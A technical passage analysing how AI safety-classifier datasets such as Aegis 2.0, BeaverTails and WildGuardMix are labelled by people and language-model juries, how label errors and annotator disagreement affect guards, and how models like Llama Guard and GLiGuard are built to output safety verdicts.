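Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, as with the random annotators. In BeaverTails, 55% of the labels are unsafe, so chance agreement is about 51% and kappa is roughly 0.63. For Aegis, using the shares of majority labels in Aegis 2.0, kappa is about 0.56 if the 74% refers to a choice between safe, unsafe and "Needs Caution", and about 0.48 if "Needs Caution" counts as safe. These are rough estimates from published percentages. A proper calculation would require the individual votes and a measure that handles more than two annotators, such as Krippendorff's alpha.

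A chance-corrected measure such as kappa can't show that the labels are right. If all twelve annotators learn the same mistaken rule in a training session, kappa goes up. It can also be low when harmful items are very rare, even if annotators make few errors.

### "Needs Caution" and the two kinds of guard

Annotators for Aegis 2.0 used the label "Needs Caution" when they had too little context to decide. It was the majority label for 3,840 samples. The guidelines also apply it to text that is toxic, unethical or contrary to social norms in general, so the label covers both cases with missing information and cases of mild harm.

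Developers training a guard that answers only "safe" or "unsafe" must decide how to label these samples. Counting them as safe produces a permissive guard, and counting them as unsafe produces a defensive one. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that users of a gaming assistant would tolerate more dark humour and dramatic scenes than business users. The unsafe share of the human-labelled samples is 52% under the permissive rule and 65% under the defensive one.

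Other projects set a default in their instructions. *AILuminate* (Ghosh et al.) says annotators should assume benign intent when a text is truly ambiguous, and flag it for further review if they can't decide. BeaverTails (Ji et al.) sets the opposite default, where a pair is safe only if the annotator confirms that it poses no risk in any of the fourteen categories.

The Aegis 2.0 paper tests only the permissive guard and leaves the defensive one for future work. The Aegis 1.0 paper tests both. Ghosh and colleagues trained Llama Guard further on 11,000 Aegis samples, once under each rule, and obtained these F1 scores:

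| Guard | OpenAI moderation set | ToxicChat | Aegis 1.0 test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama Guard | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Permissive version | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Defensive version | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.85 |

The permissive version did better on both outside datasets, and the defensive version did better on Aegis. But the Aegis result depends on whether ambiguous items count as safe or unsafe. The test set has 639 unsafe, 412 safe and 148 "Needs Caution" items. If the "Needs Caution" items count as unsafe, a permissive guard that follows its rule perfectly reaches an F1 of only 0.90, because it misses all 148. If they count as safe, a perfect defensive guard would also score 0.90. This alone could account for a gap as large as the one in the table.

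The two versions have the same average precision on Aegis (0.941) and differ by at most 0.004 on the other two sets. They rank texts about equally well and differ mainly in how readily they flag them. An operator might therefore get much of the same effect by changing the threshold of a single guard.

On SimpleSafetyTests, a set of 100 plainly dangerous prompts, the permissive version of the guard caught 98%, the defensive version 100% and the original Llama Guard 87%. The set contains no harmless prompts, so it doesn't measure how many false alarms the defensive version raises to catch the last 2%.

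### Does the annotators' background matter?

Annotators may draw on their own values when a policy leaves room for judgement. The Aegis instructions encourage this by asking annotators whether a text makes them uncomfortable. In *AILuminate*, Ghosh and colleagues instead tell annotators to apply the policy regardless of their personal views. Annotators' backgrounds probably influence their labels more under the Aegis instructions, since people differ in what makes them uncomfortable.

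Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that personal views and cultural background may have influenced the Aegis 2.0 labels, especially in ambiguous cases, and that guards trained on them could be over-defensive in some settings. They describe the annotators as ethnically and religiously diverse but don't measure whether different groups labelled differently. Twelve annotators are too few to test this reliably. For example, if the four engineers flagged content more often than the eight writers, one unusually strict engineer could be the reason.

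The Aegis annotators lived in the United States, while Ji and colleagues set the BeaverTails annotators' pay by reference to the minimum wage in Beijing. The two groups also read different answers and followed different policies, so comparing the datasets can't show whether annotators' location affects their labels. A useful experiment would give many people from each group the same conversations and instructions, then compare the differences between the groups with those within each group.

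Culture also influences the annotation policies, which even a more varied group of annotators would have to apply. The Aegis harassment category protects people aged 40 and over, veterans and employees who take statutory leave, much like an American workplace policy. The BeaverTails guidelines list the Chinese government and eating dog meat among their controversial topics.

### Should a dataset keep the disagreement?

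A majority vote hides how much annotators disagree. If 30% of all potential annotators would call an answer unsafe, three chosen at random will produce an unsafe majority about 22% of the time. The dataset records only "safe" or "unsafe", and nobody can recover the 30% from it.

This is a reason to keep the individual votes. A developer could use them to train a guard to predict the share of people who would object to a text. The operator of a children's product might block texts with a predicted share of 20% or more, while a games company might set the threshold at 60%. Three votes give only a crude estimate of that share for each item, but a guard can learn from patterns across thousands of items.

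The counterargument is that a filter has to pass or block each message, and a predicted share alone doesn't determine which. A guard can return a third verdict, such as the Aegis 1.0 guards' "Needs Caution", so that the application can warn the user or ask a person to check. But human review is slow and expensive, and the application still needs a default while it waits.

Some disagreement is also due to error. The early BeaverTails batches show that unclear instructions can cause a lot of it, and a guard trained to reproduce that disagreement would learn the annotators' confusion. Ji and colleagues asked annotators to rate their confidence from 0 to 3, which helps to show why they disagree. Two confident annotators who disagree probably read the policy differently or hold different values, while two uncertain ones may need more context.

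Applications need a threshold because they have to make a decision, but that is a weak reason to delete individual annotators' votes from the dataset. When publishers release only the majority label, every developer who trains on it has to accept the same treatment of cases where annotators disagreed.

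## Can language models supply the labels?

Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so many safety datasets also use synthetic labels, which a language model assigns. Aegis 2.0 needed them for responses because its human annotators labelled each conversation as a whole to keep the task manageable. A response guard needs a label for the response alone, and an unsafe conversation gets the same human label whether the assistant helped with a harmful request or refused it.

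### The rule in Aegis 2.0

The annotators' majority vote on a conversation also labels its prompt. For the response, Ghosh and colleagues used one of two rules:

- If the conversation is safe, the response is safe as well.
- If the conversation is unsafe, an LLM jury of three models votes on whether the response is harmful, and the majority verdict becomes the label.

The jury consists of Mixtral-8x22B and Mistral-NeMo, both from the French company Mistral, and Google's Gemma-2-27B. Each model returns a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" and, for an unsafe response, a list of harm categories. The final list contains every category that any of the three models named.

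Suppose a user asks how to shoplift and the assistant declines. The annotators label the conversation unsafe, so the prompt is labelled unsafe. If Mixtral and Gemma then label the response "safe" because the assistant refused, and Mistral-NeMo labels it "unsafe" because it discusses theft, the response is labelled safe by two votes to one. If the response had taken the conversation's label instead, a guard trained on it would have learned to flag refusals.

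The rule works less well when a harmless question gets a harmful answer. If a user asks how to buy a tiger and is told to steal one, the conversation is unsafe, so the rule labels the harmless prompt unsafe too. Ghosh and colleagues argue that a prompt that draws out a harmful answer should count as unsafe, because some jailbreaks look innocent. This is reasonable for jailbreaks, but Mistral-7B has only light safety training and could also respond badly to an ordinary question. The rule for safe conversations also has a weakness. No model checks the responses, so if the annotators overlooked something harmful in an answer, the response label repeats their mistake.

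### How the team chose the jury

WildGuard's licence ruled it out as a labeller, so Ghosh and colleagues used it only for comparison. They took 2,000 random examples from Aegis 2.0 and looked for the combination of models and instructions whose labels correlated best with WildGuard's. The fourth candidate, Nvidia's own Nemotron-4-340B, added little because its labels were so close to those of the two Mistral models, and the jury matched WildGuard slightly better without it. The team also tried eight versions of the instructions, varying how fully they described the harm categories and whether they included the whole conversation or only the response.

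This procedure selects the jury for its agreement with another model, WildGuard, because the dataset had no human labels for individual responses. WildGuard was trained largely on labels that GPT-4 assigned or checked. GPT-4's judgements therefore influenced the choice of jury, even though the team avoided using GPT-4's output in the dataset.

The models are also closely related. Rao and colleagues built WildGuard by fine-tuning a version of Mistral-7B, so the standard of comparison, two of the three jurors and the main response model all derive from one company's work. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models make more of the same mistakes when they share a developer or a base architecture. The selection test can't distinguish whether a high correlation with WildGuard means that the jury is often right or that both often make the same mistakes.

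### How much does the label source matter?

To test the jury's labels, Ghosh and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Aegis 2.0 with response labels from different sources. They then measured F1 for harmful responses on WildGuard's test set and on model responses to XSTest, both labelled by people. XSTest is a collection of prompts for testing whether a system mistakes harmless questions for harmful ones. Each score is the mean over three seeds.

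| Source of response labels | WildGuard test set | XSTest responses |
|---|---|---|
| Label of the whole conversation | 0.511 | 0.521 |
| LLM jury | 0.771 | 0.847 |
| LLM jury, plus synthetic refusals | 0.757 | 0.883 |
| WildGuard | 0.758 | 0.926 |

The paper doesn't make clear which guard is the baseline for the first row. One results table places the row under the guard trained without the synthetic refusals, and another lists it after the guards trained with them. The comparison here uses the guard trained without them, which scored 0.771 and 0.847. Either baseline shows a very large improvement over conversation labels.

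One would expect an F1 score near 0.5 from a guard that has learned to classify prompts and so flags every answer to a harmful one. Suppose a test has 100 harmful prompts and the assistant complied with 35 of them. Flagging all 100 answers gives a recall of 100% and a precision of 35%, for an F1 of 0.52.

The guards trained on the jury's labels and on WildGuard's labels score much closer together. On WildGuard's test set they differ by 0.013, and the standard deviation across seeds is about 0.01 for each, so the gap could be due to chance. On XSTest, the guard trained on WildGuard's labels scores 0.079 higher, or 0.043 higher if the jury-trained guard also gets the refusals. WildGuard itself scores 0.754 and 0.947 on the two sets, so the guard trained on its labels roughly matches it.

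Neither test is fully independent of the labels. Rao and colleagues built both test sets using the same definition of harm as in WildGuard's training data, and took responses from the same group of models. Ghosh and colleagues then selected the jury for agreement with WildGuard. This selection also favours the jury, though probably not by much, because they chose among only four models and eight sets of instructions, and people supplied the test labels. It can't explain a rise from 0.511 to 0.771. The experiment is good evidence that responses need their own labels, but it doesn't show how close the jury comes to human labelling, because no guard in the comparison was trained on human labels for individual responses.

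Scores on the Aegis 2.0 test set are harder to interpret. The team drew that set from the same dataset, so its response labels follow the same rules, and a guard scores higher by repeating the jury's mistakes. WildGuard scores 0.835 on these responses, and Meta's Llama Guard 3 0.657. Part of WildGuard's lead may come from the selection of a jury that agrees with it.

### What did the synthetic refusals add?

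The team instructed Gemma-2-27B to write the 5,200 synthetic refusals in several styles: a plain refusal, an offer of other help, an explanation of the consequences, educational information, or a turn towards a safer subject. The team counted these responses as safe from the start, so it didn't send them to the jury.

| Test | Without the refusals | With the refusals |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation set, prompts | 0.759 | 0.770 |
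| WildGuard test set, prompts | 0.833 | 0.821 |
| WildGuard test set, responses | 0.771 | 0.757 |
| XSTest, responses | 0.847 | 0.883 |
| Average of the four | 0.803 | 0.808 |
| Aegis 2.0 test set, prompts | 0.870 | 0.868 |
| Aegis 2.0 test set, responses | 0.876 | 0.866 |

The average rises by only 0.005, and four of the six individual scores fall, though Ghosh and colleagues call the improvement important. The clearest gain is on XSTest. The jury had already labelled many of Mistral's own refusals as safe, which may be why thousands of extra refusals changed so little.

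The size of the effect also depends on the instructions the guard receives with each conversation. The figures above are for instructions that list all the harm categories by name. The refusals raised the average from 0.787 to 0.813 when the instructions listed only the core categories, and from 0.793 to 0.812 when the instructions described each core category in detail. The refusals therefore help some guards more than the figures above suggest, but still far less than the jury's labels do.

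### One strong model instead of a jury

Rao and colleagues used only GPT-4 to label most of the responses in WildGuardMix. They had other models answer each prompt twice, once with instructions to comply and once with instructions to refuse. GPT-4 then labelled the results for prompt harm, response harm and refusal. If a model had been told to refuse but helped anyway, the team moved its answer to the compliant group. Aegis 2.0 has no such check on its synthetic refusals.

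The team also compared GPT-4's labels with those of human annotators on 500 items. GPT-4 matched the annotators' majority vote on 92% of the prompt labels, 95% of the refusal labels and 82% of the response labels. With a sample of 500, the 82% figure is accurate to within about three points. People also seem to find response harm the hardest of the three to judge. In the WildGuard test set, agreement between annotators, measured by a version of kappa for more than two people, was 0.50 for response harm, 0.55 for prompt harm and 0.72 for refusal.

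Three people labelled each of the 1,725 prompt–response pairs in that test set, and the team dropped any item on which no two of them agreed. The team then ran GPT-4 on the set and inspected by hand the items where GPT-4 and the annotators differed. This catches human mistakes, but it misses any error that GPT-4 and the annotators share. Every correction also moves the labels closer to GPT-4's, which slightly favours guards trained on GPT-4's labels.

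Rao and colleagues used a weaker labeller, OpenAI's moderation service, for a small part of the training data. It labelled 1,888 prompts from real chats, half of them as harmful and half as harmless, and the team considered an audit unnecessary. In their own tests, the same service reached an F1 of only 63 out of 100 on SimpleSafetyTests. Since every prompt in that set is dangerous, this means it caught about 46% of them. Some of the 944 "harmless" prompts are therefore probably harmful. The data was still useful. When the team left these prompts out, WildGuard's F1 on ToxicChat fell by 10.3 points, even though tens of thousands of synthetic prompts remained in the training data.

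### How often do models and people disagree?

The most direct recent test is in *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026). Six university students relabeled 1,275 prompts from WildGuardMix without seeing the original labels. Their labels differed from the originals for 27.5% of the prompts, with 15.2% of all prompts moving from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe.

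This isn't an estimate of the error rate in WildGuardMix, because the researchers deliberately chose difficult prompts, which a group of small classifiers had given a 35% to 65% probability of being harmful. About 70% of them were jailbreaks or other disguised requests. The students also often disagreed with one another (kappa = 0.55), so some of the new labels are no more certain than the old ones.

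Ferrao and colleagues then tested whether the human labels made better training data. They trained the same model on the same prompts with each set of labels. The human labels raised its mean F1 only slightly, from 0.800 to 0.811, even though more than a quarter of the labels were different. It seems that a model's labels for borderline prompts are often about as useful for training as one student's.

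Other work from 2026 finds moderate agreement, which varies with the material:

- In *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, individual annotators agreed with the model-made labels 88.1% of the time on simple prompts but only 72.6% of the time on responses. The responses were written to be close to the line between safe and unsafe.
- In *IndicSafe* (2026), which covers South Asian languages, GPT-4o and human annotators had a kappa of 0.64 on a sample of 3,000 responses. Many of the disagreements were about ambiguous cases.
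- In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a model and two experts judged whether a chatbot acting as a counsellor had given harmful replies. They agreed on 78% to 87% of items, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39.

Models can also agree with one another more than people do. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) had several models and paid online workers label social media posts about US elections. The models' majority vote did better than single models and exceeded the agreement between people. The workers' demographic backgrounds also affected their labels, so human labels are not a neutral standard here. But higher agreement among models is weak evidence of accuracy if they tend to make the same mistakes.

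### Do three models make fewer mistakes than one?

A jury helps most when its members make mistakes on different items. Suppose each of three models is wrong on 20% of responses, and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong only when at least two of them are:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%.

If the three models always make the same mistakes, the majority vote is wrong on 20% of items, and the second and third models add cost without reducing errors. If the models give identical verdicts on half of the items and independent ones on the rest, the majority vote is wrong on about 15%.

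*SLMJury* (2026) gives a general formula. For K judges with an error rate of ε and an average correlation of ρ between their errors, the variance of the share of judges who are wrong is

ε(1 − ε)[1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K.

The variance is inversely proportional to the number of judges when ρ is 0, but adding judges doesn't reduce it when ρ is 1. In that paper's experiments on judging whether answers were correct, the best single model was right on 89.55% of items and the best of ten three-model juries on 89.61%. The result may not carry over to safety labels, but it shows how little a jury may gain when its members are all strong.

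The choice of models in the vote therefore matters. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested different combinations and found that majority votes were most accurate when they mixed leading commercial models with openly available ones. The commercial models' terms of use made that mixture difficult for Aegis 2.0. Its team dropped Nemotron, partly because Nemotron's labels were so similar to the other models' labels, but kept two models from the same developer.

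### Why an apology can mislead the jury

Some errors are common to many models. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested how surface features of a text affect 11 models that judge safety. In one test, each model was asked which was safer, an answer or the same answer with an apology added at the start. The correct verdict is a tie, because the rest of the text is identical. In the paper's example, the assistant says it can't respond and then writes the requested tweets about a conspiracy theory anyway.

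Most of the models chose the apologetic version more often than the other. For GPT-4 Turbo, the share of verdicts for that version exceeded the share against it by 97 percentage points. The gap was 40 points for Mixtral-8x7B, a smaller relative of the Aegis juror. One model, Command R, had the opposite bias, and its larger version, Command R Plus, had almost none. When the researchers compared answers from two different models, which is closer to normal use, adding apologies to one model's answers changed its win rate by at most 15 points.

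This is a particular concern for Aegis 2.0, which uses its jury mainly to separate refusals from harmful answers. The jury might label a harmful answer safe because it apologises before complying. The experiment doesn't show how often this mistake would occur, because its models compared two answers, while the Aegis jurors judge one response at a time. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also found that a carefully selected jury was less sensitive to such features and agreed better with people, but was still biased.

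### Random errors and systematic errors

A guard can tolerate many wrong labels if they are random. Na tested this with LeanGuard, an encoder with 395 million weights, by flipping a random share of its training labels. F1, out of 100, fell slowly:

| Labels flipped | LeanGuard | T5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.04 | 80.02 |
| 10% | 82.16 | 78.68 |
| 20% | 81.54 | 76.99 |
| 30% | 80.56 | 75.43 |

LeanGuard lost about 0.8 points for each 10% of labels flipped. T5, a smaller model that reads the text with an encoder and writes its verdict with a decoder, lost almost twice as much. The LeanGuard figures come from a single seed, and its results normally vary by about 0.26 points between seeds, so the overall decline is clear but the size of each step is less certain. Even the first row contains some wrong labels, because the people and models that produced the original labels make mistakes.

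The reason for this tolerance is that random flips weaken the pattern in the labels without reversing it. Let p be the share of texts of some kind that are harmful, and η the share of labels flipped. The share labelled harmful is then

p(1 − η) + (1 − p)η = η + (1 − 2η)p.

As long as the share of flipped labels, η, is below one half, a kind of text is labelled harmful more than 50% of the time exactly when its true probability of being harmful, p, is above 50%. For example, if 30% of labels are flipped, a kind of text that is always harmful is still labelled harmful 70% of the time. A guard trained on enough examples can learn the right answer from the majority label.

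A labelling model's mistakes are concentrated in certain kinds of response, not spread out like this. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 responses, of which 1,000 apologise and then give harmful help. If 20% of all labels are flipped at random, about 800 of those 1,000 are still labelled unsafe, and the guard learns to flag them. If instead the labelling model marks 800 of the 1,000 as safe because of the apology, and makes no other mistakes, only 8% of the dataset is wrong, but the guard learns that harmful answers are safe if they begin with an apology. More data labelled by the same model would only reinforce this error.

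Experiments on other text classification tasks support this distinction. In *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022) trained BERT, a widely used encoder, to sort news articles by topic. When they made 70% of the labels wrong at random, accuracy fell by only about 10%. With four topics, the correct label was still the most common one for each kind of article. They also used labels from simple rules, such as one that recognised news about Africa by the names of countries and capitals. On a Hausa dataset where about half of these labels were wrong, accuracy fell by up to 35%. The Hausa dataset had only about 2,000 training texts, compared with 108,000 in the other, so the kind of error may not explain the whole difference.

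Zhu and colleagues also looked at how well the model fitted each label during training. Random errors stood out because they contradicted what the model had learned from similar texts. The errors from the rules followed a pattern in the text, so the model learned them about as fast as the correct labels. Methods designed to handle wrong labels gave little improvement.

Na describes the random flips as realistic label noise. They resemble the mistakes of an annotator who occasionally clicks the wrong button, but not those of a labelling model with a consistent bias. GPT-4 disagreed with people on 18% of response labels in WildGuardMix. If these were all random errors, LeanGuard's results would suggest a loss of about 1.5 points. If many of them fall on the same few kinds of response, a guard could fail badly on those while its average score hardly changed.

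Relabelling an existing dataset can introduce such a bias too. In *Protect* (2025), which describes a set of guard models for businesses, a stronger model changed about 21% of the original labels, mostly from violation to pass. The paper counts these changes as corrections. They may be, but a model simply more lenient than the original annotators would produce the same pattern.

Using several labels for each text or discarding uncertain labels recovers only part of the performance lost when a model's labels replace reference labels. *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (2025) tried both methods on four text classification datasets and recovered 60–75% of the loss. Errors can remain because a model can be confidently wrong and can repeat the same mistake when it labels a text again.

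### Where human labels are most useful

Model labels are cheap enough that a developer can make up for some of their errors by using more of them. *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (2026) compared human and model labels on tweets about security threats. When both kinds of classifier were trained on 1,497 tweets, those trained on human labels scored 2.9 to 3.3 F1 points higher than those trained on model labels. When the researchers used all 11,451 model-labelled tweets, the gap shrank to between 1.1 and 2.3 points. The model's labels cost less than 70 US cents in total, including tests of three candidate models.

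If a language model labels the conversations first, people can concentrate on the difficult items. *DT-Guard* (2026) built its training set by using a single model to relabel conversations from public safety datasets. It kept items where the new label matched the original and used repeated voting and expert checks on the others. This saves a great deal of expert time, but nobody reviews items whose matching labels are both wrong. A developer can estimate how common these errors are by having people check a random sample of the matching items.

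The test set needs human labels most. If the same model labels both the training and test data, and it wrongly labels as "safe" an answer that apologises and then complies with a harmful request, the guard gets a higher score for letting such answers through. Human annotators make mistakes too, but they are less likely to make the same ones the guard has learned.

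## How does a language model become a safety classifier?

A pretrained language model produces text, so developers have to adapt it to produce a label for a guard. They can train the model to write the label as a word, as Llama Guard does, or add a small output layer that computes a score for each label.

### Llama Guard's input and output

Inan and colleagues built Llama Guard from the smallest version of Llama 2 to keep it cheap to run. Every input to the guard has four parts:

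- an instruction to check either the user's messages or the assistant's
- a numbered list of harm categories, with what a message may and may not contain under each
- the conversation
- the required output format

When a user asks how to buy a tiger and the assistant suggests stealing one, the correct output depends on the instruction. It is "safe" if the instruction is to classify the user's message, and "unsafe" followed by "O3" on a second line if the instruction is to classify the assistant's reply. O3 is the code for criminal planning, the third category in that list. The same model does both tasks, and only the wording of the instruction changes.

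"Safe" and "unsafe" are each a single token in Llama 2's vocabulary, so an operator can use the probability that the first output token is "unsafe" as a score and choose a threshold for it. To score one category, the operator lists only that category in the prompt and reads the same probability. This takes one run per category.

Meta built Llama Guard's dataset from the opening prompts of Anthropic's red-team conversations, and had an internal Llama model write a mix of compliant answers and refusals. Meta's red team then labelled each prompt and each response separately, so Llama Guard had the human response labels that Aegis 2.0 lacks. The dataset has 13,997 prompt–response pairs, three quarters of them for training. About half of the prompts are safe and 3,915 concern criminal planning, but only 89 concern self-harm. Llama Guard's average precision of 0.842 on self-harm prompts therefore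 comes from a test set with only about 22 such prompts.

On its own test set, Llama Guard reached an average precision of 0.945 for prompts and 0.953 for responses, compared with 0.764 and 0.769 for OpenAI's moderation service. Much of that gap may be because the service was built for different categories. On OpenAI's moderation set, the service scored slightly higher, at 0.856 compared with 0.847 for Llama Guard. On ToxicChat, which neither had trained on, Llama Guard scored 0.626 and the service scored 0.588.

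### Training the guard to use the category list

If every training example contained the same six categories, the guard could ignore the list and simply memorise which texts were unsafe. It would then keep flagging drug questions after a pharmacy had removed the drugs category. Inan and colleagues changed the training examples in three ways to prevent this:

- They removed a random number of categories that the text did not violate and kept the label.
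- They removed all the categories that the text did violate and changed the label to "safe".
- They shuffled the category numbers and changed the codes in the answer to match.

After the second change, the tiger answer is labeled unsafe when criminal planning is in the list and safe when it isn't. The conversation is identical in both versions, so the guard must use the list to get both right. The shuffling stops the guard from learning that "O3" always means criminal planning.

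These changes train the guard to ignore a familiar category when it is missing from the list, but not to apply a category that never appeared in training, which is harder.

### A classification head

A classification head is a small new layer that replaces or bypasses the model's text output. After processing the input, the model has an internal state h, a list of numbers that represents the text. The head multiplies h by a small table of weights W and adds a constant b, which gives one score for each label:

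z = Wh + b.

The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If y is the correct label, the loss for one example is

L = −log [exp(z_y) / (exp(z_safe) + exp(z_unsafe))].

The loss is close to 0 when the guard gives the correct label a probability near 1, and it grows as that probability falls. Training changes the weights to reduce the loss. In the seven-billion-weight Llama 2, the internal state h has 4,096 numbers, so a two-way head needs only 8,192 weights and two constants. These usually start at random values, and the head learns from the labelled examples which features of h indicate harm.

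### A generated verdict

A guard that writes its verdict keeps the output layer from pretraining, which scores every token in the vocabulary. Llama 2 has 32,000 of them. The usual loss adds up the losses for the tokens of the correct answer, where x is the input and yₜ is the token at position t:

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

Each probability in this sum comes from a softmax over the whole vocabulary, so "unsafe" competes with "safe" and also with "I", "The" and thousands of other tokens that could begin an answer. The loss for a verdict of "unsafe" splits into two parts:

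−log p(unsafe) = −log [p(safe) + p(unsafe)] − log [p(unsafe) / (p(safe) + p(unsafe))].

The first part measures how much probability the model gives to words other than the two verdicts. The second measures how well it chooses between the two verdicts, and is the same as the loss of a two-way head.

Suppose that before fine-tuning, a model gives "safe" a probability of 2% and "unsafe" 1%, with the other 97% spread over the rest of the vocabulary. For a harmful text, the loss is 4.61, of which 3.51 comes from the low combined probability of the two verdicts and 1.10 from how that probability is split between them. A new classification head that gives each label 50% starts with a loss of 0.69. Most of the early training signal for a generated verdict therefore teaches the model to answer in the right format. The model should learn this quickly because the format is the same in every example.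 Once the two verdicts have nearly all the probability, training almost entirely teaches the model to tell safe texts from unsafe ones.

A generated verdict also has an advantage before fine-tuning begins. The choice between the two words depends on the difference between their scores, so it works like a two-way head whose starting weights come from pretraining. A model pretrained on many texts about danger may already connect "unsafe" with harmful text. For example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had trained to follow instructions, averaged an F1 of 0.738 on the four outside tests that Ghosh and colleagues used, before any safety fine-tuning. Training it on Aegis 2.0 without the synthetic refusals raised the average to 0.803. The older Llama 2 model had not learned the format. When Inan and colleagues tested it on ToxicChat without fine-tuning, it produced only malformed output, and they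 counted its average precision as zero.

### Several tasks in one pass

GLiGuard, which Zaratiana and colleagues published in May 2026, is an encoder with 0.3 billion weights that can simultaneously classify a text's safety, detect refusals, and identify any of 14 harm categories and 11 jailbreak strategies. It takes the names of the tasks and labels before the text in its input, with a marker before each label, instead of using a fixed head with a separate output for every label.

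The encoder processes all of this together, so the internal state at each marker combines information about that label, the other labels and the text. One small network, shared by all labels, turns each of these states into a score. For tasks with exactly one correct answer, such as safe or unsafe, the loss is the softmax loss of an ordinary head, computed only over the labels of that task. A text can belong to several harm categories, so there each label gets its own probability σ(sᵢ) between 0 and 1:

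L = −Σᵢ [yᵢ log σ(sᵢ) + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − σ(sᵢ))].

Here yᵢ is 1 if category i applies and 0 if it doesn't. A violent racist threat can therefore score 0.9 for both violence and hate, which a softmax would not allow. The total loss is the sum of the task losses and a term that discourages overconfidence. During training, the team shuffled the labels, dropped each one with 15% probability and sometimes removed whole tasks, much as Inan and colleagues did with categories.

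GPT-4.1 assigned one harm category to each unsafe training example, although the guard's design could use more informative labels. The guard therefore gets little training in recognising several harms in one text.

Zaratiana and colleagues combine the outputs by flagging a text if either the safety task or any harm category indicates a problem. For prompts, this raised average F1 from 87.0 to 87.7 out of 100. The largest gain was on SimpleSafetyTests, which has only harmful prompts, where F1 rose from 93.4 to 97.7. On OpenAI's moderation set, which also has harmless prompts, it fell from 73.0 to 69.0. For responses, the average did not change. They chose this rule based on its results on the same benchmarks, so the reported average is probably a little too high.

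The output design also affects speed, because a decoder needs another step for every token it writes. In the team's timings on short texts, Qwen3Guard, which has eight billion weights and writes a structured answer, took 426 milliseconds. ShieldGemma has 27 billion weights but took only 85 milliseconds because it writes a single "Yes" or "No". GLiGuard took 26 milliseconds. An operator who needs only a score from Llama Guard can likewise stop after the first token, before the category codes.

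### The JSON output of Aegis 2.0

Ghosh and colleagues trained their guards to write JSON, a text format that programs can read easily. The answer has up to three fields: a verdict on the user's message, a verdict on the response if there is one, and a list of categories if either is unsafe. In an example from Nvidia's documentation for the released guard, a user asks how to find the address of a woman's house from a picture, and the assistant suggests ways to search for it. The guard's output is:

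`{"User Safety": "unsafe", "Response Safety": "unsafe", "Safety Categories": "PII/Privacy"}`

PII stands for personally identifiable information. The guard gives verdicts on both the prompt and the response in one run, whereas Llama Guard needs two runs with different instructions. But both messages share one list of categories, so if the user makes a threat and the assistant answers with an insult, the operator can't tell from the list which message violated which category. The guard also writes the prompt verdict first, so a mistake there can influence the response verdict. The first token of the answer is always a bracket, so an operator who wants a score has to find the probability at the position of each verdict.

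### Do finer categories improve the verdict?

Ghosh and colleagues trained separate guards with instructions that gave only the names of the core categories, the core names with descriptions, or the names of all the categories, including the nine finer ones. These are the mean F1 scores behind the averages for each style, with and without the synthetic refusals:

| Categories in the instructions | Refusals in training | OpenAI set, prompts | WildGuard test, prompts | WildGuard test, responses | XSTest, responses | Average |
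|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core, names only | No | 0.789 | 0.816 | 0.753 | 0.789 | 0.787 |
| Core, with descriptions | No | 0.761 | 0.837 | 0.742 | 0.832 | 0.793 |
| All, names only | No | 0.759 | 0.833 | 0.771 | 0.847 | 0.803 |
| Core, names only | Yes | 0.780 | 0.819 | 0.766 | 0.886 | 0.813 |
| Core, with descriptions | Yes | 0.786 | 0.843 | 0.759 | 0.860 | 0.812 |
| All, names only | Yes | 0.770 | 0.821 | 0.757 | 0.883 | 0.808 |

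The paper concludes that a more detailed taxonomy makes the guard better at telling safe from unsafe text. It attributes the gain to WildGuard's data, which include many specific harms such as phishing and malware.

The table barely supports this claim. Without the refusals, listing all categories raises the average by 0.016, but more than nine tenths of that comes from XSTest, where scores vary most between seeds. The gains on the two WildGuard tests are 0.017 and 0.018, and the score on OpenAI's set falls by 0.030. With the refusals, listing only the core categories gives a slightly higher average, and the gain on WildGuard's prompts shrinks to 0.002. If phishing and malware were the reason for that gain, adding refusals shouldn't remove nearly all of it. More likely, the longer list and the refusals both help with the same XSTest responses, so the list adds little once the refusals are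 included.

The comparison also can't separate the effect of longer instructions from the effect of more specific answers, because the full list changes both. For malware, the guard learns to write "Other" with the core list and "Malware" with the full list.

Category descriptions did not help consistently either, and they lengthened each pass through the training data from 12 minutes to an hour. Ghosh and colleagues suspect that the model had already learned what the category names mean during pretraining.

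Finer categories can be useful even when they don't improve the verdict, because they let an application tell the user why it blocked a message. Ghosh and colleagues report that their guard names the category with up to 94% accuracy. The figure is generous because they group overlapping categories and accept any match within a group. For example, "Profanity" counts as correct for text that OpenAI labelled sexual, hateful or harassing. None of the nine finer categories appears in their mapping from OpenAI's categories, so the figure doesn't measure how well the guard recognises malware or fraud.

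### Applying a category that was not in the training data

If the operator of a gaming forum wanted to block requests for cheating software, a guard with a fixed head would need more training on labelled examples, because it has no output for that category. With Llama Guard, the operator can add the new harm's name and description to the category list. The guard can then compare the conversation with the description, using what the underlying model learned about cheating during pretraining. GLiGuard's design should also allow new labels, but Zaratiana and colleagues claim only that users can combine the supported ones, and they leave tests of other label sets for future work.

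Inan and colleagues used OpenAI's moderation set to test whether Llama Guard could adapt to new categories without further training. With its own categories, Llama Guard had an average precision of 0.837. Replacing them with short versions of OpenAI's categories raised it to 0.847, and adding two to four examples per category to the instructions raised it to 0.872, above the 0.856 of OpenAI's own service. The gain from the categories alone is small, and the test is easy because most of OpenAI's categories overlap with those Llama Guard was trained on.

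Further training adapts the guard more thoroughly. Llama Guard fine-tuned on only 20% of ToxicChat's training data did about as well as Llama 2 fine-tuned on all of it. So training under one policy helps a guard learn another, even if the two define harm differently.

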